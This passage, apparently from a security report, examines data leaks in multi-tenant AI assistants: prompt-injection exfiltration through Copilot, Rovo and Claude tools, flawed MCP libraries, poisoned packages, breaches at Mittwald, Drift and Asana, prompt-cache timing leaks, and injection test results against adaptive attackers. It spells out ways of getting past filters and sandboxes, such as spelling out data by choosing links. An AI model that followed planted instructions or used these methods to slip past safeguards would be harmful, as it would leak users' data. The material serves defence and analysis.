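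An application can instead strip links, images and other active content from the model's answer. The filter must then interpret the text exactly as the browser will, and finish before the browser acts. EchoLeak worked because the filter and the browser interpreted the text differently. In SearchLeak, another attack on Copilot, the browser acted before the filter had finished. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis combined this timing flaw with two others: a link could insert text into Copilot's search, and a Bing service would fetch outside addresses. TechRadar notes that the three flaws could do little harm separately. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the chain in June 2026 and rated its severity 6.5 out of 10, partly because it needed a click.

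Displaying answers as plain text avoids the filter's problems, and NVIDIA suggests disabling active content entirely as a last resort. But this would not have stopped Rovo's page-reading tool, which sent the data before any answer appeared.

That leaves restricting what tools can send. Anthropic's page-reading tool for Claude could not open an address that the model had composed. It could open addresses from the user, from search results and from pages it had already read. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, so that the model could spell out a name by choosing which links to follow. Each choice among 26 letters carries

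log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

so a ten-letter employer's name takes ten page requests. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in the pages it had read.

Microsoft has had to keep fixing data-theft attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more on 3 December 2026, about eighteen months after the EchoLeak disclosure. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. The last one worked even though Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox blocked outbound traffic. Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no misuse. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal,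 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, is a broader restriction that limits the outbound requests that could carry data away. It doesn't stop planted text from making an answer wrong. Willison approves of the design because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but he infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode is not for everyone because it removes some useful functions.

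The freezer firm would face the same choice. Its vendor could display answers as plain text and remove the page-reading tool, but the saleswoman would then have to look up hospital tenders herself. If the vendor later added a tool for sending email, that would create a new way for data to leave, even if the tool passed its own review.

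## One flawed library in many applications

The vendor's teams wrote only part of the code in the sales assistant. The functions that send and receive MCP messages come from a library, a package of ready-made code that many companies install unchanged. A fault in the library affects every product that uses it, and a team that reviews only its own code won't see it.

MCP's official TypeScript library could send one customer's data to another, and its maintainers had to fix this flaw twice in 2026.

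### Two customers with the same request number

Suppose the vendor used this library to build the MCP server that offers "find_contacts". The saleswoman at the freezer firm looks up the university hospital. A moment later, a salesman at the refrigerator maker, another of the vendor's tenants, looks up a clinic.

An MCP server can work on several requests at once, so each request has a number, which the server repeats in its answer. Clients built with the library number their requests from 0, so two conversations with separate clients can both produce requests 0, 1 and 2.

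This is harmless if each client gets its own transport, the object in the server program that passes messages back and forth. But a developer can create one transport when the program starts and use it for every client. According to the maintainers' advisory in GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), the transport keeps a list of which connection is waiting for each request number, and a second request with the same number overwrites the first entry.

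| Event | Connection listed for request 2 |
|---|---|
| The freezer firm's client sends request 2, about the hospital | Freezer firm |
| The refrigerator maker's client sends request 2, about the clinic | Refrigerator maker |
| The database returns the hospital's record | Refrigerator maker |

The server therefore sends the hospital's record, with the freezer firm's notes, to the refrigerator maker.

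Neither user did anything unusual. The database checked each firm's token and returned the right record for each, but the mistake happened as the responses were sent back to the users. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* confirms that the leak can occur even when the server enforces authorisation correctly on every request, so testing only the permission checks would not find it.

Two requests collide only if they have the same number and overlap in time. If requests with a given number arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and each takes T seconds, the chance that another arrives before the server has answered the first is

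1 − e^(−λT)

Suppose each firm makes three lookups an hour, each lookup takes 0.6 seconds, and every lookup has the same number because the application opens a new client each time. In a trial with one firm, about 0.05% of lookups, or one in 2,000, would collide, so the trial could easily end before anyone saw the fault. With 200 firms, about 9.5% would collide, or 57 lookups an hour.

Developers can also give each client its own transport but connect them all to one server object, which runs the tools. That object stores only the newest transport, so progress reports from a running tool, and in some cases final answers, can reach the wrong client.

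The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25536. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, it affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and scores 7.1 out of 10 for severity. Version 1.26.0, which the maintainers announced as the fix in February 2026, stops with an error when an application tries to share either object unsafely.

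### An early warning and a second appearance

A user had described the problem almost eleven months earlier, on 17 March 2025. In *Multiple clients to the same SSE connection?*, chazcb (2025) reported that when a second client connected to a shared server object, the first client's answers went to the second. The user called the library's README, its page of introductory instructions, "just a touch misleading" because its example connected every client to the same server object.

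A contributor from Anthropic replied that each connection probably needed its own server object. chazcb got this to work and suggested leaving the report open until the README covered it. Another user suspected that the library's developers had only run such servers on their own laptops. That would explain why they missed the fault, since a server on a laptop usually has a single client.

The February repair did not carry over to version 2 of the library. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *MCP-SDK* that versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the new server package had the same fault, now called CVE-2026-111770, while the version 1 line had been safe since 1.26.0. A team that installed the February fix and later moved to one of these version 2 releases lost the protection. Version 2.3.0 restored it in October.

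The README examples were again unsafe. Until the October fix, the official examples for Express, Fastify, Hono and Node, four common ways to run a web server in JavaScript, created one object at the start and shared it. Cornelißen thinks that anyone who followed them probably copied the fault. Unlike a bug in the library itself, the copied code is part of each company's own program, so updating the library doesn't change it.

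### October's five advisories

The maintainers published five advisories for the TypeScript library on 20 October 2026. For three of them, installing the new version is not enough.

| Flaw | What can go wrong | Severity | What the developer must do besides updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-111770 | One client receives another's answer | High | Stop sharing server objects and transports |
| CVE-2026-111771 | The server accepts tokens meant for another service | Medium | Turn on a check and supply the token's recipient |
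| CVE-2026-111768 | One request uses up the server's memory | High | Set a limit on the size of tool inputs |
| CVE-2026-111769 | A client sends secrets to another site after a redirect | Medium | Nothing |
| CVE-2026-111767 | Experimental background tasks are not tied to the session that created them | High | Nothing |

In the first case, the update makes the application fail visibly instead of leaking silently. *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (Releasebot, 2026) warns that an application that uses one transport for everyone will fail on its second request. On a plain Node server without its own error handling, the failure can crash the whole program. A developer who hadn't read the notes might go back to the old version to restore service, which would also bring back the leak.

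Some setups fail only when two requests overlap, so a developer who tests the update with one request at a time could miss the failure. The lasting fix is to create a new server object and transport for each request or session. This also closes the leak on the old versions, so changing the application's code matters more here than installing the update.

In the second case, the library did not check a token's audience, meaning its intended recipient. The July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Security considerations* require every server to make this check. Model Context Protocol's *Require authorization* explains that the library's new version makes it only if the developer fills in a setting called "expectedResource". A server that relies on the defaults can therefore break the project's own rule, unless its developer adds a check by hand.

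The library leaves the check off because its maintainers don't know what name each company's authorisation server writes into its tokens, and a wrong guess would lock out every user. The developer also has to add code that reads the recipient from each token. If they fill in the setting but forget this code, the server rejects every request.

Developers who use Express must also update a separate Express package, because its previous version ignores the setting and skips the comparison. TypeScript flags this mistake, but a team that writes plain JavaScript would get no warning. Its connector would appear to have the check but would still accept tokens meant for other services.

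Attackers can exploit the memory flaw without logging in. By default, the library accepted requests of up to 4 megabytes but didn't limit how many separate items a request could contain, so one full of tiny items could crash the server. The new limit is also off until the developer sets it, because the right number depends on the tools. A limit of 1,000 items might suit a tool that looks up one hospital but break one that imports a whole price list.

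The redirect flaw could be fixed without knowing the details of each application. The old client could follow a redirect to another site and send that site an API key and, in some cases, the secret an application uses to log in. The new client follows redirects only within the same site by default. Applications that rely on redirects to another site have to change a setting, but all others get the protection by updating.

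The fixed versions came out on 2 October, 18 days before the advisories. The release notes describe the changes as new behaviour and new options, not as security fixes. Delaying the advisories gives users time to update before attackers learn the details, but a team that read only the release notes had little reason to update quickly, and even less to turn on two optional settings.

### Similar faults in the Python and Go libraries

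The official Python library for MCP had a flaw that could expose an application's login credentials. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the library did not always check an MCP server's reply about which authorisation server to use. A malicious MCP server could name an authorisation server that belonged to the attacker, or give the real one's name with the attacker's address.

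The application then sent the attacker its client secret, which works like a password for the application. It also sent the one-time login code and the secret that normally makes a stolen code useless. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, used these to obtain a valid token in a test. When a person had to approve the login, they saw the genuine login page, so nothing looked wrong.

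The fix came out on 7 September in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. Two of the library's login components, both for programs that run unattended, remain exposed after the update until the developer sets "issuer" to the right authorisation server. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. An application that may have connected to a malicious server also needs a new client secret, because the old one works until someone changes it.

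An earlier Python flaw was also only partly fixed. Before version 1.27.2, the server library identified a session only by its number and did not check who had opened it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), anyone with a valid login who obtained the number, for example from a log, could send requests in that session. The new version compares the application that opened the session with the one making the request. But the vendor's assistant is a single application that serves 200 firms, so this comparison does not distinguish between them. The vendor also has to supply each user's identity.

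Libraries in different languages have also had the same unsafe default. A developer may run an MCP server on their own computer without requiring a login, assuming nobody else can reach it. But a malicious web page can use DNS rebinding to send requests to that server through the developer's browser and use its tools. GitLab records that the TypeScript library added protection by default in version 1.24.0, although developers with custom set-ups had to add it themselves. The Go library had the same gap until version 1.4.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34742*.

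This repetition more likely comes from an assumption both teams made about local servers than from copied code, because a Go program can't simply reuse TypeScript code. Shared designs can therefore spread a fault even where companies install different libraries.

### Accidental faults and poisoned releases

The flaws in the MCP libraries were mistakes, and attackers have exploited other mistakes in Langflow, an open-source tool for building LLM applications from visual blocks. Before version 1.3.0, a Langflow function meant to check a user's code also ran parts of it, and anyone who could reach the server could use this function without logging in. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, as exploited. In March 2026, Langflow disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-33017, that also let strangers run code without logging in, and attackers were using it within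 about a day.

Other packages are harmful by design. The package postmark-mcp let AI applications send email through the email service Postmark, but Postmark had not published it. Its first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, added code that secretly sent the package's author a copy of every email. If the sales assistant had used it to send quotes to hospitals, the author would have received them all.

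LiteLLM is a library that gives applications a single way to call models from many providers, so it often runs on computers that hold the API keys for all of them. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, through the project's normal download channel. Both stole credentials from the computers that installed them. The malicious code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

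An accidental fault does harm only if the application uses the faulty part and something triggers it, such as two overlapping requests. A malicious release can start stealing keys as soon as a developer installs or runs it. An accidental leak through a shared transport ends when the server stops sharing it, but removing a malicious release does not recover stolen keys, so the company also has to replace every key the package could have read.

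Updating quickly protects a team from an accidental fault but makes it one of the first victims of a poisoned release. A reasonable compromise is to wait a few days before installing routine updates but to install security fixes at once. This depends on maintainers labelling security fixes clearly, and the October release of the TypeScript library would have looked routine to a team that followed this rule.

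### How quickly repairs reach applications

Shared code also has an advantage, because one repair can protect every application that uses it. Suppose 200 companies each write their own connector code, and each has a 10% chance of mixing up its customers' answers. On average, 20 would have the fault, and each would have to find it separately. If they all use one library with the same 10% chance, the expected number is still 20, but either all 200 have the fault or none do. If the library does have it, one tester can find it and one team can write the repair for everyone.

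The maintainers of the official MCP libraries have also promised quick repairs. Top-tier libraries, including those for TypeScript and Python, should get fixes for critical bugs within seven days, according to the project's announcements, collected in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026). Most companies could not promise nearly as much for connector code of their own. But a fix reaches users only when developers install it and, for three of October's flaws, also change their own code. If 80% of developers updated and half of those made the extra change, only 40% of the affected applications would be safe.

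Nobody appears to have published how many applications run repaired versions. The official MCP libraries have passed five billion downloads, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year, but that total combines old and new versions.

Individual cases suggest that some repairs take months to arrive. The web-hosting company Vercel publishes mcp-handler, a package that relies on the TypeScript library. The package accepted library versions with the February flaw, though its own code was not at fault. On 1 April, eight weeks after the library's advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) advised mcp-handler users to move to version 1.1.0. Developers who had installed only mcp-handler might not have known that the February warning applied to them.

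Automated tools can speed this up by proposing updates, but a proposed security fix can still go uninstalled. Renovate's *Update dependency @modelcontextprotocol/sdk to v1.26.0* (2025) dates from 2 December 2025, when it would have fixed the DNS rebinding flaw in a project that used version 1.17.3. Renovate later changed the target to 1.26.0, the February release, so the proposal had evidently gone unaccepted for about two months. It eventually closed automatically. This is only one project, so it is weak evidence about others.

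The delay may matter less for deliberate attacks than the severity scores suggest. Snyk's *Race Condition Affecting @modelcontextprotocol/sdk package* (2026) gives the February flaw a 0.02% score on a standard forecast of whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The forecast doesn't cover accidental leaks. The refrigerator maker could still receive the freezer firm's record by accident, and if its salesman said nothing, the vendor and the freezer firm might never find out.

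A vendor can at least check its own product. A standard command lists every installed version of the library, including copies installed as dependencies of other packages. The list won't show whether a developer copied the unsafe example from the README, so someone also has to read the code that creates the server.

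## One shared service behind many customers

The sales assistant's two hundred client firms all use one running system, with one set of servers and one store of access tokens, so an attacker who gets in once may reach every firm. When a library has a fault, by contrast, an attacker still has to break into each company that installed it.

### How sharing changes the size of a loss

Suppose a service has N customers, and p is the chance that an attacker breaks into a given system in a year. If each customer has a separate system and break-ins are independent, the number of customers affected has mean Np and variance

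Np(1 − p)

If all N customers share one system and a break-in exposes everyone, the mean is still Np, but the variance is

N²p(1 − p)

The table shows the difference for 1,000 customers and a 1% chance of a break-in.

| | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of customers affected in a year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 99 |
| Chance that nobody is affected | 0.004% | 99% |
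| Chance that all 1,000 are affected | Practically zero | 1% |

The freezer firm's own risk is 1% in both columns, so it may not care which design its vendor chooses. The difference matters to anyone who has to deal with many victims at once. The vendor would have to warn every client and replace every token in the same week, and an insurer could receive a thousand claims together.

A shared service also has a less informative safety record. If p is 1%, the chance of ten years without a break-in is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If p is 5%, the chance is still about 60%. A customer who sees ten years without a break-in therefore learns little about whether p is 1% or 5%.

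Most real services lie between these extremes, because a break-in may expose only some customers. If ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, the variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 32 customers, ten times the figure for separate systems. A vendor that separates most of its system but shares one part between customers can still have years in which many of them are affected.

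The model holds p constant, but sharing probably changes it, because one successful attack on a shared system pays the attacker N times as much. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000, succeeds 1% of the time and yields data worth $2,000 per firm. Attacking the freezer firm alone would bring in $20 on average, far less than the attempt costs. Attacking a system that holds all two hundred firms' data would bring in $4,000 on average. Firms too small to interest a criminal separately can become a worthwhile target together.

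A specialist operator may be able to lower p. A freezer maker is unlikely to employ people to watch its logs at night, while a vendor with two hundred clients can spread that cost. If sharing cut p from 1% to 0.2%, the mean for 1,000 customers would fall from ten to two, but the standard deviation would still be about 45. Sharing can therefore improve the average and still make the worst year far worse. The operator would have to lower p to about one in 100,000 to bring the standard deviation back to 3.

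### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald is a German company that hosts websites, mainly for web agencies. It offered an MCP server that let customers connect their AI assistants to mStudio, the control panel for their websites. In October 2026, an attacker used a flaw in this server to read the session tokens of customers who had used it. A session token keeps a user logged in after the service has checked their password and any second factor, so a thief who has the token needs neither.

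The attacker prepared for about a week, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), which summarises Mittwald's own German-language reports. The attacker first tested the flaw on the evening of 21 October, when many administrators were busy with an unrelated emergency in PHP. From 23 October they registered test accounts, as an ordinary customer might, and tried simple injection attacks. On 27 October they registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later.

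Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November, eight days after the exploit and two weeks after the first test. It locked the attacker's first account, identified the MCP server as the way in and switched it off. The next day, it blocked projects that showed traces of the attacker, stopped new sign-ups and disabled mStudio logins and SSH remote access. It restored both on 7 November.

By then Mittwald had counted 56 compromised customer projects. Each token had its owner's rights in mStudio, so it gave access to every project that person could reach. An agency may manage dozens of clients' websites from one account, so a handful of tokens could explain all 56. Those clients may never have heard of MCP. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reports that the company gave agencies template messages to inform their clients.

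*Mittwald gehackt* ("Mittwald hacked"), an account by Cyberdine Systems, another hosting company, reports signs that the attacker had fetched files, databases or mailboxes from some of the projects. Mittwald has found no sign that anyone published customer data.

Revoking the session tokens did not undo everything the attacker could have done with them. A website's files often contain passwords for its database, mail accounts and outside services. Mittwald therefore told customers who had used the MCP server since 27 October to replace those credentials too. It also told them to look for SSH users they had not created, which an attacker could use to return.

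Mittwald says the breach affected only customers who had used the MCP server. N in the model was therefore the number of people who had connected an AI assistant, which was smaller than the whole customer base. The breach took only one flaw, and the attacker needed no stolen password to get started because anyone could register an account. Many shared services let strangers sign up, and an attacker who does so can test the boundary between customers from the inside.

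By 13 November, Mittwald had not published the detailed report it had promised for that week, and the cause of the flaw was still undisclosed. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the fault could be in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library. A fault in the library could also affect other companies' servers.

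A second attack followed overnight into 12 November, through a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald took the site offline and again shut down mStudio and SSH, along with its customer centre, as a precaution. It said it had found no access to internal systems and that nobody had taken over or defaced the site. It restored the services on 13 November but left the MCP server off and directed customers to a command-line tool.

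Hosted websites and mailboxes kept running through the second attack, but every customer lost the control panel twice in eight days, including those who had never connected an AI assistant. When customers share a system, the response to a breach can therefore disrupt more of them than the breach itself.

### The suggestion that the attacker used AI

Robert Meyer, Mittwald's managing director, believes the attacker used AI tools because the logs show some steps only seconds apart that would take a person much longer. Ordinary scripts can work that fast too. Martin reports that Mittwald offered no other evidence and did not immediately respond when asked how it had distinguished AI tools from scripts.

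Meyer may be right, since AI models can now find and exploit flaws with little help, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Whether a person or an AI sent the requests, the breach spread because the server returned tokens that belonged to other customers.

### The tokens that Drift held

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It held OAuth tokens that let it connect to customers' other services, such as Salesforce. In August 2025, attackers used stolen copies of these tokens to take data from Drift's customers.

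The break-in began in Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's finding that intruders had access to this account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's systems. They then got into Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the tokens.

Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers then exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, and possibly for longer. The attackers used valid tokens from an application that Salesforce's customers had approved, and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

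Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The chat agent mattered because it held so many companies' tokens. The known attack route did not involve tricking a language model.

The attackers also searched the stolen data for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords. This extended the damage to people who had never used Drift. The internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) used Salesforce for customer support, so the attackers could read what its customers had written in support tickets. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* reports that the data contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

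Other customers lost much less. The search-software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was unaffected and that the attackers could have reached just one email account, through a separate integration called Drift Email. Google reported that the attackers used Drift Email tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts, and that they could not have reached any account not connected to Drift. Each customer's loss depended on what it had allowed Drift to do, whereas the simple model treats all affected customers' losses as equal.

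Central control also helped to end the theft. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, which protected every customer at once, including those that had noticed nothing. But this was 12 days after the first known thefts, and the compromise of Drift Email tokens became known only on 28 August.

In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were in that cloud environment. The damage from a break-in at such a service depends largely on whether one intruder can read every stored token.

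### Asana and the information a server keeps in memory

Data can leak between customers without an attacker. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data to MCP users at another. It took the server offline and brought it back on 17 June. Asana said the bug affected about 1,000 customers and described the cause as a software fault, not a break-in.

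The exposed material could include tasks, projects and comments, but only those that the affected MCP user had permission to see. The Drift case had a similar limit, but Asana's customers shared a running server, which did not properly separate its state (the information a program keeps while it works) by customer. The fault Cornelißen described in MCP's TypeScript library, which sends one client's answer to another, is also a failure to separate state.

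A user who sees an unfamiliar project may assume that a colleague created it, so such a leak can go unnoticed for weeks. Asana found the bug after its server had been running for about five weeks.

A server that is supposed to keep nothing between requests can still have this problem. In 2026, IBM warned that terraform-mcp-server, which connects AI applications to the cloud infrastructure tool Terraform, could expose data to the wrong session when it ran in "stateless" mode. The flaw has a severity score of 10.0. IBM advises operators who cannot update to turn that mode off or restrict the server to a single trusted tenant.

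MCP's move to self-contained requests doesn't clear the memory of the program that handles them, so developers who adopt the new rules still have to test with several customers at once.

Customers may also be able to reach data stored before a service became shared. n8n-MCP is a server for the workflow-automation tool n8n, and operators can switch it from serving one customer to serving many. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-55608* (2026) records that a logged-in tenant could read or delete backups made before the switch, because they were stored under a default label instead of a tenant's own. The severity score is only 4.2, and version 2.57.4 contains the fix. But any vendor that starts with one client and later adds others could easily make the same mistake, because tests that use only new data would miss it.

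### A host of more than 3,000 MCP servers

Smithery.ai hosts MCP servers for developers. A developer links a GitHub repository, and Smithery builds the code into a package and runs it. Ferry's *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* describes a flaw that researchers at the security company GitGuardian found in this process.

Each project could specify the folder Smithery built it from. Smithery did not restrict this setting to the developer's own files, so a malicious project could copy files from the build machine. Those files included an administrative credential with much broader access than the build needed. An attacker with this credential could have run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and intercepted the API keys that passed through them.

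Running each customer's server as a separate package gave little protection because one credential controlled them all. Stolen API keys would also have worked at the services that issued them, so an attacker could have reached databases and email accounts that Smithery did not run. Smithery fixed the flaw quickly after GitGuardian reported it. The 3,000 figure is the number of servers an attacker could have reached, not the number of victims.

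| Case | What the customers shared | How the exposure arose | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittwald | Credentials: a server with access to customers' session tokens | An attacker with an ordinary account exploited a flaw | 56 compromised projects |
| Salesloft Drift | Credentials: a store of OAuth tokens | Intruders moved from a GitHub account to a cloud environment | Over 700 organisations potentially affected |
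| Asana | State: the memory and data handling of one running server | A bug, with no attack needed | About 1,000 customers |
| Smithery | Administrative access: one credential for all hosted servers | Researchers found an unrestricted build setting | Over 3,000 servers within reach |

These cases can't show whether sharing a service makes break-ins more likely, because a breach that affects hundreds of companies makes the news and most small breaches at single companies don't. They do show fairly well how far one fault can spread.

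They also suggest asking a vendor that promises separate systems about credentials, state and administrative access separately. The sales assistant's vendor might give each firm its own vector store, which would stop a search from returning another firm's documents. That would not protect the freezer firm's database token if the vendor kept all two hundred tokens in one place. Even separate vector stores and separately stored tokens would not help if a single administrator's key opened everything.

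### Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

Customers of the same model provider can also share a prompt cache. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a vendor's standing instructions. The provider can save the model's intermediate results for that text and reuse them when another request starts the same way, which saves money and makes answers start sooner.

The saving can be visible from outside. If a prompt has n tokens and the first k are already in the cache, the time until the answer starts is roughly

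t = a + b(n − k)

where a is a fixed delay and b is the processing time per token. A surprisingly fast answer suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. If different customers use the same cache, one of them can test guesses about what another has sent.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for this effect. It compared response times for prompts that should have been cached with times for new prompts, and repeated the test across separate accounts. It detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache between different customers. OpenAI's shared cache was for an embedding model.

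The measurements establish that information leaked, but reading a stranger's prompt this way would be hard. The cache matches only from the start of the text, so an attacker has to guess everything up to the point of interest exactly. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating it would be fast whether or not anyone else had sent that prompt. Entries usually expire within minutes or hours. An attacker could use this method to check a few likely prompts, but it is a poor way to discover an unknown document.

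Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between customers. According to OpenAI's current documentation, organisations do not share prompt caches. In February 2026, Anthropic began separating caches on its own service by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account.

Separating caches by organisation does not fully solve the problem for the sales assistant. The provider treats the vendor as one organisation, so requests from all two hundred client firms could use the same cache. Suppose the context starts with the same instructions for every firm, followed by the user's question. A salesman at the refrigerator maker could type a question about the university hospital's renewal and time the reply. If it came quickly, he might infer that somebody at another firm had just asked the same thing.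 He would not learn the discount, because the permission check keeps the freezer firm's documents out of his context.

The vendor can prevent this by opening each firm's standing instructions with a tenant identifier that users cannot change, so that the refrigerator maker's prompts never match the freezer firm's. Companies that run their own models can get the same result with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which lets an application add a secret value to each cache entry. Either way, the system has to process and store the common instructions once per firm instead of once for everyone, so the cache saves less.

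## Defences that constrain the whole data flow

Even if the sales assistant's vendor has separated its tenants' data, tokens and prompt caches, a rival's email can still be in the freezer firm's own correspondence, and the model may read it while it has access to the firm's prices. The vendor can use training and filters to make the model less likely to follow planted instructions. It can also design the application so that the model can do little harm even if it follows them.

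Retrieval gating, outbound restrictions and argument checks limit the harm at single points. Some newer designs follow the data through the whole run instead.

### Training and input filters

Developers train a model to resist injection by showing it many attacks and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI needed a stronger attacker partly because its latest models scored too well on common tests for those tests to measure progress.

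Filters work outside the model. In many of its products, Anthropic runs what it calls probes, which inspect tool results and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode in Claude Code adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past one check on the incoming text and another on the resulting tool call. Microsoft combines a filter with spotlighting, a way of marking outside text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

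The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report Anthropic published with the model in 2026, includes results from the security-testing company Gray Swan. Gray Swan selected 1,804 public-competition attacks that had worked on several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. The attacks tried to cause serious harm, such as data theft or unauthorised payments.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
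|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their injection probes. In the tool-use scenarios, which most resemble the sales assistant, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0% even after 15 attempts.

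Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Fable 5.2 came out in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Cheaper models matter too, because vendors often use them for large numbers of simple requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5.

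A score on a fixed set of attacks can go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the Gray Swan test. The rate was 4.8% on the later version, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The testing procedure also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

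### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can see that an email failed and write a different one. To imitate this, Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade, which refines its attacks by trial and error. In a test of coding agents, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning.

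| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked fairly safe against the earlier attacker but failed almost every time against the stronger one. A low success rate therefore depends as much on the attacker as on the model. The probes helped a great deal, but the attacker still succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios when given 200 attempts.

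Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know how their target works, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Those objections are fair for a private system, but a rival could open a trial account with the sales assistant's vendor and practise on the same application, much as Mittwald's attacker used test accounts.

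Most of Fable 5.1's failures resulted from another safeguard, a classifier that looks for cyberattack requests. In the stronger test, the classifier passed about 64% of requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This shows that a safeguard against one danger can increase another, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks sent to Opus 4.8, since the classifier may have sent away the most aggressive ones.

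In a separate test of web browsing, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. Those attacks came from earlier testing against Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence of how auto mode would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### A low rate over many attempts

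If each attempt succeeds with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose r is 0.1% and the rival emails all two hundred of the vendor's client firms. If employees' questions bring the email into the model's context ten times at each firm, n is 2,000, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Cutting r to 0.01% would lower this to about 18%, so better models are worth having. For small r, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after roughly 0.69/r attempts, which is 690 at 0.1% and 6,900 at 0.01%. After a tenfold improvement in the model, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many emails for the same chance of success, and emails cost almost nothing.

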